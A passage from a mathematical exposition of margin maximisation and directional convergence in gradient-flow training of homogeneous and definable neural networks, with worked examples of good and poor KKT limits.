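| 0 | 0.894 | 0.584 | 0.310 |
| 10 | 0.829 | 0.738 | 0.201 |
| 100 | 0.841 | 0.799 | 0.125 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.044 |
| limit | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0 |

The normalised margin drops to about 0.83 and then recovers over the rest of training, while the smoothed margin rises throughout. A rising smoothed margin therefore does not guarantee a rising normalised margin early in the late phase, when the gap between the two is still wide.

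### Deriving the growth

The derivation starts with Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. Scaling the weights by c multiplies qᵢ by c^L. Differentiating both sides of qᵢ(cθ) = c^L qᵢ(θ) with respect to c, and then setting c = 1, gives

θ·∇qᵢ = L qᵢ.

So the inner product of the weights with the gradient of an output depends only on the output itself, however complicated the network is.

Under gradient flow with the exponential loss, the weights move at velocity dθ/dt = Σ e^(−qᵢ) ∇qᵢ. Taking the inner product with θ and applying Euler's theorem gives the growth of the norm:

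½ dρ²/dt = θ·dθ/dt = Lν, where ν = Σ e^(−qᵢ) qᵢ.

Every qᵢ is at least q_min, which is at least ln(1/R), so ν ≥ R ln(1/R). This lower bound is positive when R < 1, so the norm increases throughout the late phase.

Next, split the velocity into a radial part, which points along θ and changes only its length, and a tangential part, which is perpendicular to θ and changes only its direction. The radial part has length Lν/ρ. If ω is the angular speed, meaning the speed of the unit vector θ/ρ, the tangential part has length ρω. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squares add up to the squared speed, which is also the rate at which the loss falls:

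−dR/dt = L²ν²/ρ² + ρ²ω².

The logarithm of the smoothed margin is ln ln(1/R) − L ln ρ, and its rate of change is

d(ln γ̃)/dt = (−dR/dt)/(R ln(1/R)) − L²ν/ρ².

Replacing R ln(1/R) with the larger number ν can only reduce the right-hand side. Substituting the formula for −dR/dt then cancels the radial terms and leaves

d(ln γ̃)/dt ≥ ρ²ω²/ν.

The right-hand side is never negative, so the smoothed margin never decreases. It strictly increases whenever the direction of the weights is changing.

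Radial motion that scales the weights by c > 1 multiplies ρ^L by c^L and ln(1/R) by at least c^L, so it cannot lower the ratio ln(1/R)/ρ^L. Tangential motion under gradient flow lowers the loss R without changing the norm ρ, so it raises the ratio.

The inequality becomes clearer with ln ρ in place of time. Since ln ρ grows at the rate Lν/ρ², dividing by this rate gives

d(ln γ̃)/d(ln ρ) ≥ L × (angle turned per unit of ln ρ)².

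The angle the weight vector turns per unit increase in ln ρ is its tangential speed divided by its radial speed. This ratio is the tangent of the angle between the weight vector and the negative gradient.

In the two-weight network with output abx and one training example, the inequality holds with equality. At a = 2 and b = 1, the negative gradient points along (1, 2) and the weights point along (2, 1). The angle between them has cosine 0.8 and tangent 0.75, so ln γ̃ grows at 2 × 0.75² = 1.125 times the rate of ln ρ. A 1% increase in the norm therefore raises the margin by about 1.1%. When b reaches 3, the same increase in the norm raises the margin by only 0.04%, because the weights and the negative gradient are nearly aligned.

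### How fast the loss falls and the norm grows

Monotonicity also shows that the loss tends to zero, which the theorem does not assume. The loss falls at least as fast as the radial motion alone would make it fall, which is L²ν²/ρ². Here ν is at least R ln(1/R). Since γ̃ never drops below its value at t₀, ρ^L is at most ln(1/R)/γ̃(t₀). Combining the two bounds gives

d(1/R)/dt ≥ L² γ̃(t₀)^(2/L) (ln(1/R))^(2−2/L).

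The quantity 1/R must therefore grow without limit and, as in the linear case, so must the norm. In the other direction, the gradient of each output is at most a constant times ρ^(L−1), which limits how fast the loss can fall. The two bounds match up to constants, and Lyu and Li obtain

R(t) of order 1/(t (ln t)^(2−2/L)) and ρ(t) of order (ln t)^(1/L).

For L = 1 these are the rates for linear classifiers, 1/t and ln t. For a two-layer network they become 1/(t ln t) and √(ln t). Greater depth makes the loss fall faster by a factor of order (ln t)² at most.

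The norm grows extremely slowly in deep networks. If the norm of a four-layer network followed (ln t)^(1/4) exactly, it would grow by 19% between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000. The outputs, which scale with the fourth power of the norm, would double.

### From a growing margin to a stationary point

A margin that never decreases could still converge to a poor value. *Flavors of Margin* (2024), which extends the theory to other norms, makes this point about its own monotonicity theorem. Lyu and Li used how much the margin grows, as well as the fact that it grows, to learn about the limit.

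The smoothed margin cannot exceed the largest normalised margin that any direction achieves, so ln γ̃ can rise only by a finite amount, while ln ρ goes to infinity. The inequality for d(ln γ̃)/d(ln ρ) then implies that the angle between the weights and the negative gradient must repeatedly become arbitrarily small. For example, if the smoothed margin and the norm of a four-layer network both double, the average squared tangent of this angle over that stretch is at most (ln 2)/(4 ln 2) = ¼, so at some moment the angle is no more than 27 degrees.

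A small angle between θ and the negative gradient matters because the negative gradient, Σ e^(−qᵢ) ∇qᵢ, has almost the form that the KKT conditions require. It is a combination of the output gradients with positive coefficients. If θ points in the same direction, then θ is also such a combination, with multipliers λᵢ proportional to e^(−qᵢ). Rescaling the weights to make the margin exactly 1 preserves this relation, because in a homogeneous network it multiplies all the output gradients by the same positive factor.

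The other KKT condition is that examples beyond the constraint have multiplier zero. The multipliers e^(−qᵢ) are never exactly zero, so this condition holds only approximately. If an example's output exceeds q_min by d, its multiplier is e^(−d) times that of the worst example, and after rescaling the example lies beyond the constraint by d/q_min. The error is the product of these two numbers. Since d e^(−d) is at most 1/e, the error is at most 1/(e q_min), which vanishes as the outputs grow.

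Lyu and Li express this using approximate KKT points. A weight vector is an (ε, δ)-KKT point if it meets the margin constraints, θ = Σ λᵢ∇qᵢ holds up to an error of length ε, and each product λᵢ(qᵢ − 1) is at most δ. For the rescaled weights during training, ε is at most a constant times √(1 − cos α), where α is the angle between the weights and the negative gradient, and δ is of order 1/ln(1/R).

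This gives only a very weak guarantee at finite times. Once the loss is low enough for δ, ln ρ may have to increase by an amount of order 1/ε² before the flow is certain to have passed an (ε, δ)-KKT point. At the rate the norm grows, this takes a time doubly exponential in 1/ε². In a four-layer network whose norm followed (ln t)^(1/4), increasing ln ρ by just 1 from t = 1,000 would take until about t = 10¹⁶⁴. The bound covers the worst case, and the weights may align much sooner, as they do in the two-weight network.

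### The theorem about limit directions

A limit direction is one that θ/ρ approaches arbitrarily closely at arbitrarily late times. At least one exists, because unit vectors in a finite-dimensional space cannot keep away from every point of the sphere. The moments of near-perfect alignment might in principle occur only when the weights are far from a given limit direction. The proof rules this out as follows, for any small number η:

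1. Wait for a late time when θ/ρ is within η of the limit direction, and when the total growth still to come in (ln γ̃)/L is at most η³.
2. Follow the flow until ln ρ has increased by η. The average squared tangent over this stretch is at most η³/η = η², so at some moment the weights and the negative gradient are almost aligned.
3. The angle turned per unit of ln ρ is bounded, so the direction moves by at most a constant times η during the stretch. At the moment of alignment, the weights are still close to the limit direction.
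4. Repeat with smaller and smaller η. This produces a sequence of approximate KKT points that converges to the limit direction, rescaled to margin 1, while the errors ε and δ tend to zero.

A limit of approximate KKT points is an exact KKT point if the constraints satisfy a regularity condition called the Mangasarian-Fromovitz constraint qualification. This condition requires a single direction that raises every output whose constraint holds with equality. The weight vector θ is such a direction because, by Euler's theorem, moving along it raises each of those outputs at the rate L.

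Every limit direction of gradient flow, rescaled to have margin 1, is therefore a KKT point of the max-margin problem, though a KKT point need not have the largest margin. The proof does not establish that the limit direction is unique, which Ji and Telgarsky later proved for definable networks.

Lyu and Li also restate the result in terms of a support vector machine. For a smooth network, let θ̄ be a limit direction and represent each input x by the vector ∇f(θ̄; x), which has one entry per weight. Then θ̄ is the max-margin direction for a linear classifier on these vectors. This holds because Euler's theorem makes the network's output at θ̄ proportional to the inner product of θ̄ with ∇f(θ̄; x), and because KKT points of the linear problem are optimal. However, the vectors depend on θ̄, so one cannot use the restatement to find the limit without training the network. The restatement also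 establishes that θ̄ is optimal only among linear classifiers on these vectors, not necessarily among all settings of the network's weights.

### Weaker assumptions than a parallel result

Nacson, Gunasekar and colleagues (2019), in *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models*, independently reached a similar conclusion for gradient descent with the exponential loss. Their theorem states that the limiting direction is a first-order stationary point of the max-margin problem, but it assumes much more about how training turns out:

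| | Nacson and colleagues | Lyu and Li, gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Twice continuously differentiable | ReLU allowed |
| Training loss | Tends to zero | Falls below a threshold once |
| Direction of the weights | Converges | No assumption |
| Relative sizes of the examples' losses | Converge | No assumption |
| Gradients of the support vectors' outputs | Linearly independent | No assumption |

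The last assumption fails if the training set contains the same example twice and that example is a support vector, because the two gradients are identical. It also fails if there are more support vectors than weights, because the gradients must then be linearly dependent. Nacson and colleagues note that for linear classifiers the assumption holds when the data come from a continuous distribution, but they give no such guarantee for deep networks.

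Assuming that the relative losses converge also removes a difficulty. These losses determine the multipliers in the KKT conditions, so the multipliers then converge too. Lyu and Li avoid the assumption by selecting times at which the weights are well aligned, regardless of what happens in between. Nacson and colleagues, however, treated finite steps from the start. Lyu and Li also cover finite steps, but only for smooth networks, so their theorem for ReLU networks applies only to gradient flow.

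### Other losses

For a general loss ℓ, the numerator of the smoothed margin becomes ℓ⁻¹(R), the output at which a single example would have loss R. For the logistic loss this is ln(1/(e^R − 1)), which is nearly ln(1/R) when R is small. Lyu and Li prove the same growth inequality for a family of losses that includes the exponential loss, the logistic loss and e^(−u³). The norm grows more slowly when the loss has a steeper tail. With e^(−u³), the outputs grow only like the cube root of ln t, so the norm grows like (ln t)^(1/(3L)).

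### More than two classes

A network for C classes has C outputs, called scores, and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin of an example is the score of its true class minus the highest score among the other classes, and the margin of the network is again the smallest example margin over the training set. The normalised margin is the network's margin divided by ρ^L, as before.

Cross-entropy is not a function of this margin alone, because every wrong class contributes to the loss. Let sᵢⱼ be the true class's score on example i minus the score of wrong class j. The example's loss is then

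ln(1 + Σⱼ e^(−sᵢⱼ)) = ln(1 + e^(−q̃ᵢ)), where q̃ᵢ = −ln Σⱼ e^(−sᵢⱼ).

This is the logistic loss applied to q̃ᵢ, a softened version of the example's margin. If the true class has score 5 and two other classes have scores 3 and 2, the margin is 2 and the softened margin is 1.69. The softened margin never exceeds the true margin and is at most ln(C − 1) below it.

The proof for two classes then carries over with few changes. The late phase begins when the total cross-entropy R falls below ln 2, and the smoothed margin is ln(1/(e^R − 1))/ρ^L. It can differ from the normalised margin by up to about ln(n(C − 1))/ρ^L. For 50,000 examples and ten classes, the numerator of this bound is 13.0, compared with 10.8 for two classes.

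The max-margin problem is now to minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to sᵢⱼ ≥ 1 for every example i and every wrong class j. Each example therefore has C − 1 constraints and can be a support vector with respect to some wrong classes but not others.

### Measuring each layer separately

In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the weights of any single layer doubles the output. Lyu and Li call this stronger property multi-homogeneity and use it to define a second normalised margin, which divides q_min by the product of the layers' norms instead of ρ^L. The corresponding smoothed margin also never decreases in the late phase and strictly increases whenever any layer's direction changes.

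This version does not depend on how the total norm is shared among the layers. In the two-weight network with a and b positive, it equals ab/(ab) = 1 throughout training, while the ordinary normalised margin rises from 0.4 towards 0.5.

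## Whether the weights settle into a fixed direction

Lyu and Li proved that every limit direction of gradient flow satisfies the KKT conditions, but not that there is only one limit direction. This left open the possibility that the weights move back and forth between KKT directions forever. Ji and Telgarsky ruled this out in 2020 for the homogeneous networks in common use. A proof from November 2026 extends directional convergence to a much wider class of networks and losses.

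### What could keep changing

In a homogeneous network, f(θ; x)/ρ^L is the output at the unit vector θ/ρ. If θ/ρ converges, this scaled output converges for every input x. The predicted label for x then eventually stops changing if the limit isn't zero.

Without directional convergence, the theory guarantees only that the normalised margin converges, because the smoothed margin rises to a limit and the gap between the two vanishes. This convergence determines only the limit of the smallest scaled output on the training set. The other outputs could keep rising and falling, and the predicted labels of new inputs could keep changing. The error rate on new data would then depend on when training stopped, as would saliency maps, which use gradients to show which parts of an input affect the output most.

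A network's predictions can change after it first classifies every training point correctly. Ji and Telgarsky trained a two-layer network with 10,000 squared ReLU units on points in the plane, and its outputs across the plane continued to change after that stage.

### A flow that never stops circling

Lyu and Li give an example in which the direction has no limit. They adapted the "Mexican hat", a function known from earlier work on gradient flows that do not converge to a point. Their model has three weights, θ = (x, y, z), and every training example has the same label times output:

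q(θ) = ρ^L (1 − f).

Here f depends only on the direction θ/ρ. Let r be the distance of θ/ρ from the z-axis, φ its angle around that axis, and s = 1/(1 − r²). Then

f = e^(−s) (1 − C sin(φ − s)), where C = 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1 − r²)³),

and f = 0 on the equator, where r = 1. The normalised margin is 1 − f, so it takes its maximum value of 1 at every point of the equator.

The sine term cuts a groove into f that winds around the axis infinitely often as it nears the equator. The factor C balances the outward and sideways motion, so that a flow starting on the curve φ = s stays on it. (Lyu and Li print the exponent in C as 4, which is right for the flat version of the hat. On the sphere, their own equations for the flow require 3.)

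On this curve the sine is zero and the normalised margin is 1 − e^(−φ). The margin rises throughout, as the theory requires, and each full turn shrinks its distance from 1 by a factor of about 535. By the time r² reaches 0.99, φ is 100 radians, or about 16 turns, and the margin is within 10⁻⁴³ of its maximum. The direction never stops circling, and every point of the equator is a limit direction.

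All these limit directions have the largest possible margin, so the margin can converge to its optimal value without the weights converging in direction. Smoothness does not guarantee convergence in direction either, because the function can be adjusted to have any number of continuous derivatives, as Ji and Telgarsky note.

### Definable functions

To exclude such behaviour, Ji and Telgarsky require the network to be definable, a notion from mathematical logic. A function is definable if its graph belongs to an o-minimal structure, which is a collection of subsets of the line, the plane and each higher-dimensional space. The collection contains every set described by polynomial equations and inequalities, and it is closed under finite unions and intersections, complements, products and projections. The key restriction is that every subset of the line in the collection must be a finite union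 of points and intervals.

The sine function on the whole line is not definable, because its zeros are infinitely many separate points. The Mexican hat is not definable for the same reason, since for a fixed angle φ the difference f − e^(−s) changes sign infinitely often as r approaches 1.

The usual building blocks of networks are definable. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) describes three structures of increasing size. The first contains only the sets that polynomials describe. The second adds analytic functions on bounded boxes, such as sine on a bounded interval, and the third adds the exponential and the logarithm. Within each structure, sums, products, compositions, inverses and maxima of definable functions are also definable. This covers ReLU units, max-pooling, skip connections and the cross-entropy loss.

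*SAD Neural Networks* (Kranz, Gallon and colleagues, 2025) adds several smooth activation functions to the list, including the logistic function and the hyperbolic tangent. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in GPT-3, is not in any of the three structures but belongs to another.

A definable function of one variable is eventually monotone, so it has a limit, possibly an infinite one. Directional convergence would follow immediately if the path of the weights were definable, but a differential equation built from definable functions can have solutions that are not definable. For example, the equations dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x contain only polynomials, but their nonzero solutions circle the origin forever, so their coordinates are never eventually monotone. These equations do not describe a gradient flow. A proof of directional convergence therefore has to use the fact that the weights follow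 a gradient, as well as definability.

### Why a rising margin does not bound the path

The growth inequality for the smoothed margin bounds the square of the angle that the weight vector turns per unit of ln ρ, but bounding the length of the path requires a bound on the sum of the angles. For example, if the weight vector turns by 1/k radians during the k-th unit, the squares add up to about 1.64, which is compatible with a bounded margin, but the angles add up to infinity.

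For gradient flow on a function f that decreases to zero inside a bounded region, mathematicians have a standard tool. A desingularising function Ψ is an increasing function with Ψ(0) = 0 that rescales the values of f so that the slope never becomes small:

Ψ′(f) ‖∇f‖ ≥ 1.

This is a Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality. Along the flow, Ψ(f) falls at the rate Ψ′(f)‖∇f‖², which is at least ‖∇f‖, the speed of the flow. The remaining path length is therefore at most the current value of Ψ(f).

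For f = x⁴, Ψ(f) = f^(1/4) works, and for f = e^(−1/x²), Ψ(f) = 1/√(ln(1/f)) works. In both cases Ψ(f) = |x|, the remaining distance to the minimum at x = 0. The second function is so flat near zero that no power of f works, and a structure that includes the exponential can contain functions like it.

Definability guarantees that a suitable Ψ exists. It provides a definable curve that descends to f = 0 and, at each small value of f, passes through a point whose gradient norm is at most twice the smallest at that value. The curve has finite length and f is monotone near its end, so each value of f there determines the remaining distance along the curve. That distance, multiplied by a constant, serves as Ψ. The length of the curve therefore bounds the length of every gradient flow path, up to the same constant.

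### How Ji and Telgarsky bounded the path

"Directional Convergence and Alignment in Deep Learning" proves that the curve traced by θ/ρ, where ρ is the norm of the weights θ, has finite length. The theorem assumes a definable, locally Lipschitz, homogeneous network trained with the exponential or logistic loss, and it applies from the late phase of training onward. Finite length implies directional convergence and is slightly stronger, because a curve of infinite length can still converge to a point.

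The natural quantity to rescale is a − γ̃, the gap between the smoothed margin and its limit a. The standard tool can't be used directly because the weights grow without bound and follow the gradient of the loss R, which points in a different direction from the gradient of γ̃. Earlier results on unbounded paths required either analytic functions, which excludes ReLU, or a structure without the exponential, which excludes the logistic loss.

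Let Gᵣ and Gₜ be the lengths of the radial and tangential parts of the gradient of γ̃, and Hᵣ and Hₜ the same lengths for R. If s is the length of the path that θ/ρ has covered, then

dγ̃/ds = ρ (Gₜ + Gᵣ Hᵣ/Hₜ).

The proof needs a lower bound on this rate, so that every bit of turning comes with enough growth in the margin. There are two cases, depending on how Gₜ compares with ρ^(L/3) Gᵣ:

1. **Gₜ is at least a constant times ρ^(L/3) Gᵣ.** The first term, ρGₜ, is then enough. Ji and Telgarsky prove that Ψ₁′(a − γ̃) ρ‖∇γ̃‖ ≥ 1 throughout this region for some desingularising function Ψ₁. The comparison curve now runs to infinity, but its direction still traces a path of finite length, and the radial part of the gradient is too small to add more than a finite amount.
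2. **Gₜ is smaller than that.** The gradient of the loss is then almost radial, with Hᵣ/Hₜ at least of order ρ^(2L/3), and the second term is at least of order ρ^(1+L/3)‖∇γ̃‖. Because of the extra factor ρ^(L/3), a weaker inequality suffices. To prove it, Ji and Telgarsky divide θ by ρ^(1+L/3), which moves points near infinity to points near the origin, and apply the bounded version there.

The flow may switch between the two cases infinitely often, so the proof needs one function Ψ that works for both. Definability also implies that the difference between the slopes of Ψ₁ and Ψ₂ has a constant sign near zero. One slope is therefore at least as large as the other there, and Ψ can be the function with that slope. The remaining length of the path is then at most a constant times Ψ(a − γ̃).

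The argument proves that Ψ exists without identifying it, so it gives no rate of convergence. Ji and Telgarsky considered only binary classification, though they expected their tools to extend directly to cross-entropy. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* uses the same method to prove directional convergence for nearly homogeneous networks, including some with skip connections. For steepest descent in other norms, the main theorem of *Flavors of Margin* covers only limit points.

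### When the gradient settles too

Directional convergence of the weights does not by itself imply that the gradient converges in direction. Suppose two support vectors have outputs of 1,000 and 1,003. The difference is only 0.3%, and a gap of 3 becomes negligible relative to the outputs as they grow. But the first example has e³, or about 20, times as much weight in the gradient as the second. Small shifts in the outputs could therefore swing the gradient back and forth between the two examples while the weights hardly change direction.

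Ji and Telgarsky's alignment theorem shows that the angle α between the weights and the negative gradient tends to zero under one further condition, that the gradient of each example's output is locally Lipschitz in the weights. Deep linear networks and squared ReLU networks satisfy this condition, but ReLU networks do not, because their gradients jump. Lyu and Li had shown only that α becomes arbitrarily small at certain times, which was enough for the KKT conditions.

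The proof tracks the quantity

J = ‖∇ ln(1/R)‖² / ρ^(2L−2),

given here for the exponential loss. By Euler's theorem, the radial part of the gradient in this formula, divided by ρ^(L−1), tends to La. Late in training J is therefore close to (La)²/cos²α. If α became large again after a moment of near-perfect alignment, J would have to increase by a definite amount. However, the total increase still to come in J is at most a constant times the total increase still to come in the smoothed margin, and that tends to zero.

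If the outputs are twice continuously differentiable, this argument holds without definability. It then applies even when the weights circle endlessly, as in the Mexican hat example, where the gradient turns with them.

For deep linear networks, alignment gives a short proof that training finds the max-margin classifier. The gradient for each layer is a column vector times a row vector, so a layer that aligns with its gradient must become rank one. Working down from the last layer shows that neighbouring layers share singular directions. The inner product of a layer's weights with their gradient is also the same for every layer, so the ratio of any two layers' norms tends to 1. Finally, β must point along the negative gradient of the loss with respect to it, and in the limit only the max-margin direction satisfies this.

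The only assumption is that the total loss starts below ℓ(0), so the proof doesn't need the convergence that Gunasekar and colleagues assumed or the condition on the support vectors in Ji and Telgarsky's 2018 paper. This threshold on the loss is stricter than the one in the 2018 paper. But under that paper's conditions on the starting weights, the loss tends to zero, so it eventually falls below ℓ(0) and the new result then applies.

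### Margins in trained image classifiers

Ji and Telgarsky also tracked the margins of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in three networks. They removed the biases from a simplified AlexNet, which made it homogeneous of degree 5, and used standard versions of DenseNet and ResNet, which have skip connections and biases. They trained all three networks on random batches of 512 images, without momentum or a weight penalty, until the loss was around 10⁻⁸ or lower.

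Very small steps could make the margins appear to have converged when they had only slowed down. The plots therefore show the margins against ln(n/R), which measures how far the loss has fallen, instead of against the number of steps. On this scale the individual margins levelled off in all three networks. Using full gradients on a subset of the data made the curves smoother but changed little else.

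The results suggest that directional convergence, or something close to it, is common outside the theorem's assumptions, but they do not test this directly. The plots track outputs on the training images rather than weights. They also divide all margins by the median non-negative margin at each moment, which hides any growth or decline that the examples share. Finally, a finite run cannot distinguish convergence from a drift as slow as 1/k radians per unit of ln ρ.

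### A theorem for every smooth definable loss

The mathematician René Thom asked whether a gradient path of an analytic function must approach from a definite direction when it converges to a point. Kurdyka, Mostowski and Parusiński proved in 2000 that it must. The gradient conjecture at infinity is the corresponding statement for paths that go to infinity. In 2025 Kranz and colleagues still listed it as open for structures that contain the exponential function, which are the ones relevant to classification losses.

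*On the gradient conjecture at infinity* (Do, Jentzen and Kuckuck, 2026) proves the conjecture for every o-minimal structure. If θ(t) follows the gradient flow of a continuously differentiable definable function, then the direction of θ(t), as seen from any fixed point, traces a path of finite length. The theorem does not require homogeneity, correct classification or a particular kind of loss. It covers fully connected networks with biases if the activation function and the loss are definable and continuously differentiable.

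This includes regression with the squared loss, where the weights can also diverge. Kranz and colleagues proved that gradient flow on a broad class of smooth definable losses either converges to a critical point or goes to infinity. For several common activation functions, if the target is a polynomial of degree two or more and the network and dataset are large enough, no finite weights fit the data exactly, but the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero. The weights must therefore go to infinity once the loss is low enough, and by the new theorem their direction converges.

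The difficulty in the proof is the same gap between turning and its square. For a path that goes to infinity, let r = 1/ρ and u = θ/ρ, and let h = F/√(1 + F²), which squeezes the values of F into a bounded range. With time rescaled by a factor α(t), the flow becomes

dr/dt = −α r² ∂h/∂r and du/dt = −α ∇ᵤh,

where ∇ᵤ is the gradient along the unit sphere. The direction u moves at speed α‖∇ᵤh‖, but this motion lowers h only at the rate α‖∇ᵤh‖². If ‖∇ᵤh‖ is 0.01, moving the direction by one unit of length lowers h by just 0.01, and nothing stops the gradient from becoming smaller still.

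Do and colleagues therefore replace h with a stretched version that falls by at least a fixed amount for each unit that u moves. Unlike Ψ in the earlier proof, the stretching can depend on r as well as on h. They divide the possible pairs (r, h), for small r, into finitely many regions with definable boundaries, and choose a different stretching in each. Combining these gives a bounded function Q that satisfies, between any two late times,

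change in Q ≤ −(length of the path of u) + ∫ m(r) |dr/dt| dt,

where m has a finite integral near r = 0. The last term is there because a change in r alone can now raise Q. A function that decreases along every solution of a differential equation is a Lyapunov function, and Q is one apart from this error term. Since Q is bounded, the path of u can be infinitely long only if the error is infinite.

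Late in the training of a homogeneous network, the norm r always grows, so it passes each value only once and the error is at most the integral of m. In general, the norm can shrink and grow again many times, so Do and colleagues need a separate estimate to show that the total error is finite.

Definability is essential here too. For any smooth function g of one variable, the function

F(x, y) = −g′(x) y − ∫₀ˣ (1 − g″(s)g(s)) ds

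has a gradient flow that follows the curve y = g(x), as one can check by differentiating. Do and colleagues take g(x) = x sin x. The flow then follows the path (t, t sin t), whose slope as seen from the origin swings between −1 and 1 without end. This F is analytic, so even analyticity does not guarantee a limiting direction at infinity.

### What the general theorem leaves open

The theorem requires a continuous gradient, which rules out ReLU units. The results for homogeneous and nearly homogeneous networks allow ReLU, but only with exponential-type losses and only after the loss has fallen below a threshold. None of these theorems therefore covers a ReLU network that has biases in several layers and is trained on the squared loss.

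The theorem also applies only to gradient flow, not to finite steps. Kranz and colleagues explain that their methods do not carry over to gradient descent, with or without random batches, because they cannot control the second derivatives of the loss when the weights are unbounded. Those derivatives determine how far a finite step strays from the flow.

Adaptive methods such as Adam raise a further problem because they use past gradients to rescale the step for each weight. Do and colleagues extend their theorem to flows whose gradient is rescaled by a matrix that depends on the current weights, but only for paths that keep returning close to some finite point. For paths that go to infinity, they cite an example of a smooth function built from polynomials and a rescaling under which the direction does not converge.

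A finite path can also take extremely long to complete. In the linear problem with examples (1, 0) and (0, 2), the direction turns only 37 degrees over all of training, but it converges at a logarithmic rate.

The theorem does not identify the limiting direction, and in a network that is not homogeneous the direction may not determine the outputs. For example, suppose the network v tanh(wx) is trained with the squared loss on two inputs, x = 1 and x = 2, both with target 1. No finite w gives an exact fit, because tanh w and tanh 2w are equal only at w = 0, where the output is 0. Starting from v = w = 1, gradient flow therefore sends w to infinity while v tends to 1, so the direction of (v, w) tends to (0, 1). If both targets are 5 and the flow starts from v = 5 and w = 1, then v tends to 5 and the limiting direction is again (0, 1), but the outputs tend to 5 instead of 1.

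## How good the solutions are: stationary points and true maximum margins

The KKT theorem for homogeneous networks does not show how close gradient flow comes to the largest possible margin. In a deep network, the constraints involve products of weights and are not convex, so the KKT conditions guarantee only that no small change improves the solution to first order. A KKT point can be the global optimum, a local optimum with a smaller margin, or a point that arbitrarily small changes can still improve.

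### A diagonal network with a good and a bad KKT point

Take one positive example, (2, 1), and a two-layer diagonal network in which the two weights of each chain start equal. The flow keeps them equal, so a single number uⱼ describes chain j, and the output on the example is f = 2u₁² + u₂². The max-margin problem is to minimise ½(u₁² + u₂²) subject to f ≥ 1. The gradient of f is (4u₁, 2u₂), so a KKT point must satisfy

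u₁ = 4λu₁, u₂ = 2λu₂ and λ(f − 1) = 0.

If u₁ is nonzero, then λ = ¼, and the second equation forces u₂ = 0. If u₂ is nonzero, then λ = ½ and u₁ = 0. Apart from changes of sign, the only KKT points are therefore these two:

| KKT point | λ | Squared norm | Normalised margin | 2λxⱼ for the zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/√2, 0) | ¼ | ½ | 2 | ½ |
| (0, 1) | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The point (0, 1) has half the best normalised margin, and it is not even a local minimum of the norm. Moving to (ε, √(1 − 2ε²)) keeps the output at exactly 1 and lowers the squared norm to 1 − ε². The point still satisfies the KKT conditions because they involve only first-order changes, and this decrease is of order ε². The two points also predict differently, since (1/√2, 0) classifies by the sign of the first coordinate and (0, 1) by the sign of the second.

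Gradient flow is du₁/dt = 4g u₁ and du₂/dt = 2g u₂, where g is the absolute value of the loss's slope. The ratio u₁/u₂² is therefore constant, so the weights move along a parabola u₁ = c u₂². As the weights grow, their direction tends to (1, 0) if c is positive, although this can take extremely long if u₁ starts tiny. The direction tends to (0, 1) only if u₁ starts at exactly zero.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, use the same construction with the coordinates swapped. The construction does not contradict the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues that two-layer diagonal networks minimise the ℓ₁ penalty, because that theorem excludes a negligible set of starting points.

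The example also clarifies Lyu and Li's restatement of the KKT theorem, in which the limit is a support vector machine on the gradient vectors ∇f(θ̄; x). The inner product of two such vectors is the network's tangent kernel at θ̄, which measures the similarity of two inputs. At (0, 1), the gradient vector is (0, 2x₂), so the kernel is 4x₂x₂′ and ignores the first coordinate. At (1/√2, 0), the kernel is 2x₁x₁′ and ignores the second. Each point solves the support vector machine problem in its own kernel, so we cannot use this kind of optimality to tell the good point from the bad one.

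A support vector machine that uses the kernel at the starting weights is a different classifier. Ji and Telgarsky plotted one for their wide two-layer squared ReLU network, and its outputs were not close to the trained network's.

### The check that the KKT conditions leave out

In a two-layer linear network, let hidden unit j have incoming weights wⱼ and output weight vⱼ. The classifier depends only on the products bⱼ = vⱼwⱼ. For a given bⱼ, the squared norm vⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖² is at least 2‖bⱼ‖, with equality when |vⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖. The conservation law between layers ensures this balance in the limit. The max-margin problem therefore becomes minimising Σ‖bⱼ‖ under linear constraints, which is convex.

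Let cⱼ be the sum Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ, restricted to the input coordinates that feed unit j. The convex problem has two optimality conditions:

- If bⱼ is nonzero, it points along cⱼ, and cⱼ has length 1.
- If bⱼ is zero, cⱼ has length at most 1.

The KKT conditions of the original problem include the condition on nonzero units but don't constrain a zero unit, because all the gradients for its weights vanish. In the diagonal example, the last column of the table gives the corresponding length, and (0, 1) fails the check with a value of 2.

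Vardi and colleagues prove that, for any two-layer linear network without shared weights, the limit is a global optimum if no hidden unit has zero incoming weights there. They consider this condition reasonable because gradient descent often ends at networks without such units. But the condition excludes the sparse classifiers that diagonal networks favour. With a single training example, every chain can stay nonzero only if all the input coordinates have the same magnitude. In the example above, even the global optimum has a zero unit.

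### A ReLU network that misses the maximum margin

In a ReLU network, a unit can be useless at the start without having zero weights. Vardi and colleagues take two positive examples, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), and two hidden units. Unit 1 starts active on both examples with a positive output weight, and unit 2 starts active on neither. Unit 2 then has zero gradient and never moves. The horizontal weight of unit 1 stays bounded while its vertical weight grows without limit, so unit 1 ends up pointing straight up. Rescaled to margin 1, the limit is

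w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2, w₂ = (0, 0), v₂ = 0,

with squared norm 8. Unit 2 has not shrunk, but its weights become negligible relative to those of unit 1.

A small change improves this solution. It moves w₁ to (0.05, 1.8), w₂ to (−0.447, 0) and v₂ to 0.447, and leaves v₁ at 2. On (1, ¼), unit 1 still outputs 1. On (−1, ¼), unit 1 contributes 0.8 and unit 2 contributes 0.2. The network therefore outputs 1 on both points, and the squared norm falls to 7.64. Smaller changes of the same form also lower the norm, so the limit is not a local optimum.

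The best solution uses one unit for each example and has squared norm 16/√17, or about 3.88. Training therefore ends at a normalised margin of 0.125 when 0.258 is possible. For the examples (1, h) and (−1, h), training reaches a solution with squared norm 2/h, while the best solution has squared norm 4/√(1 + h²). The ratio between them grows without limit as h shrinks. At h = 0.01, the squared norms are 200 and about 4.

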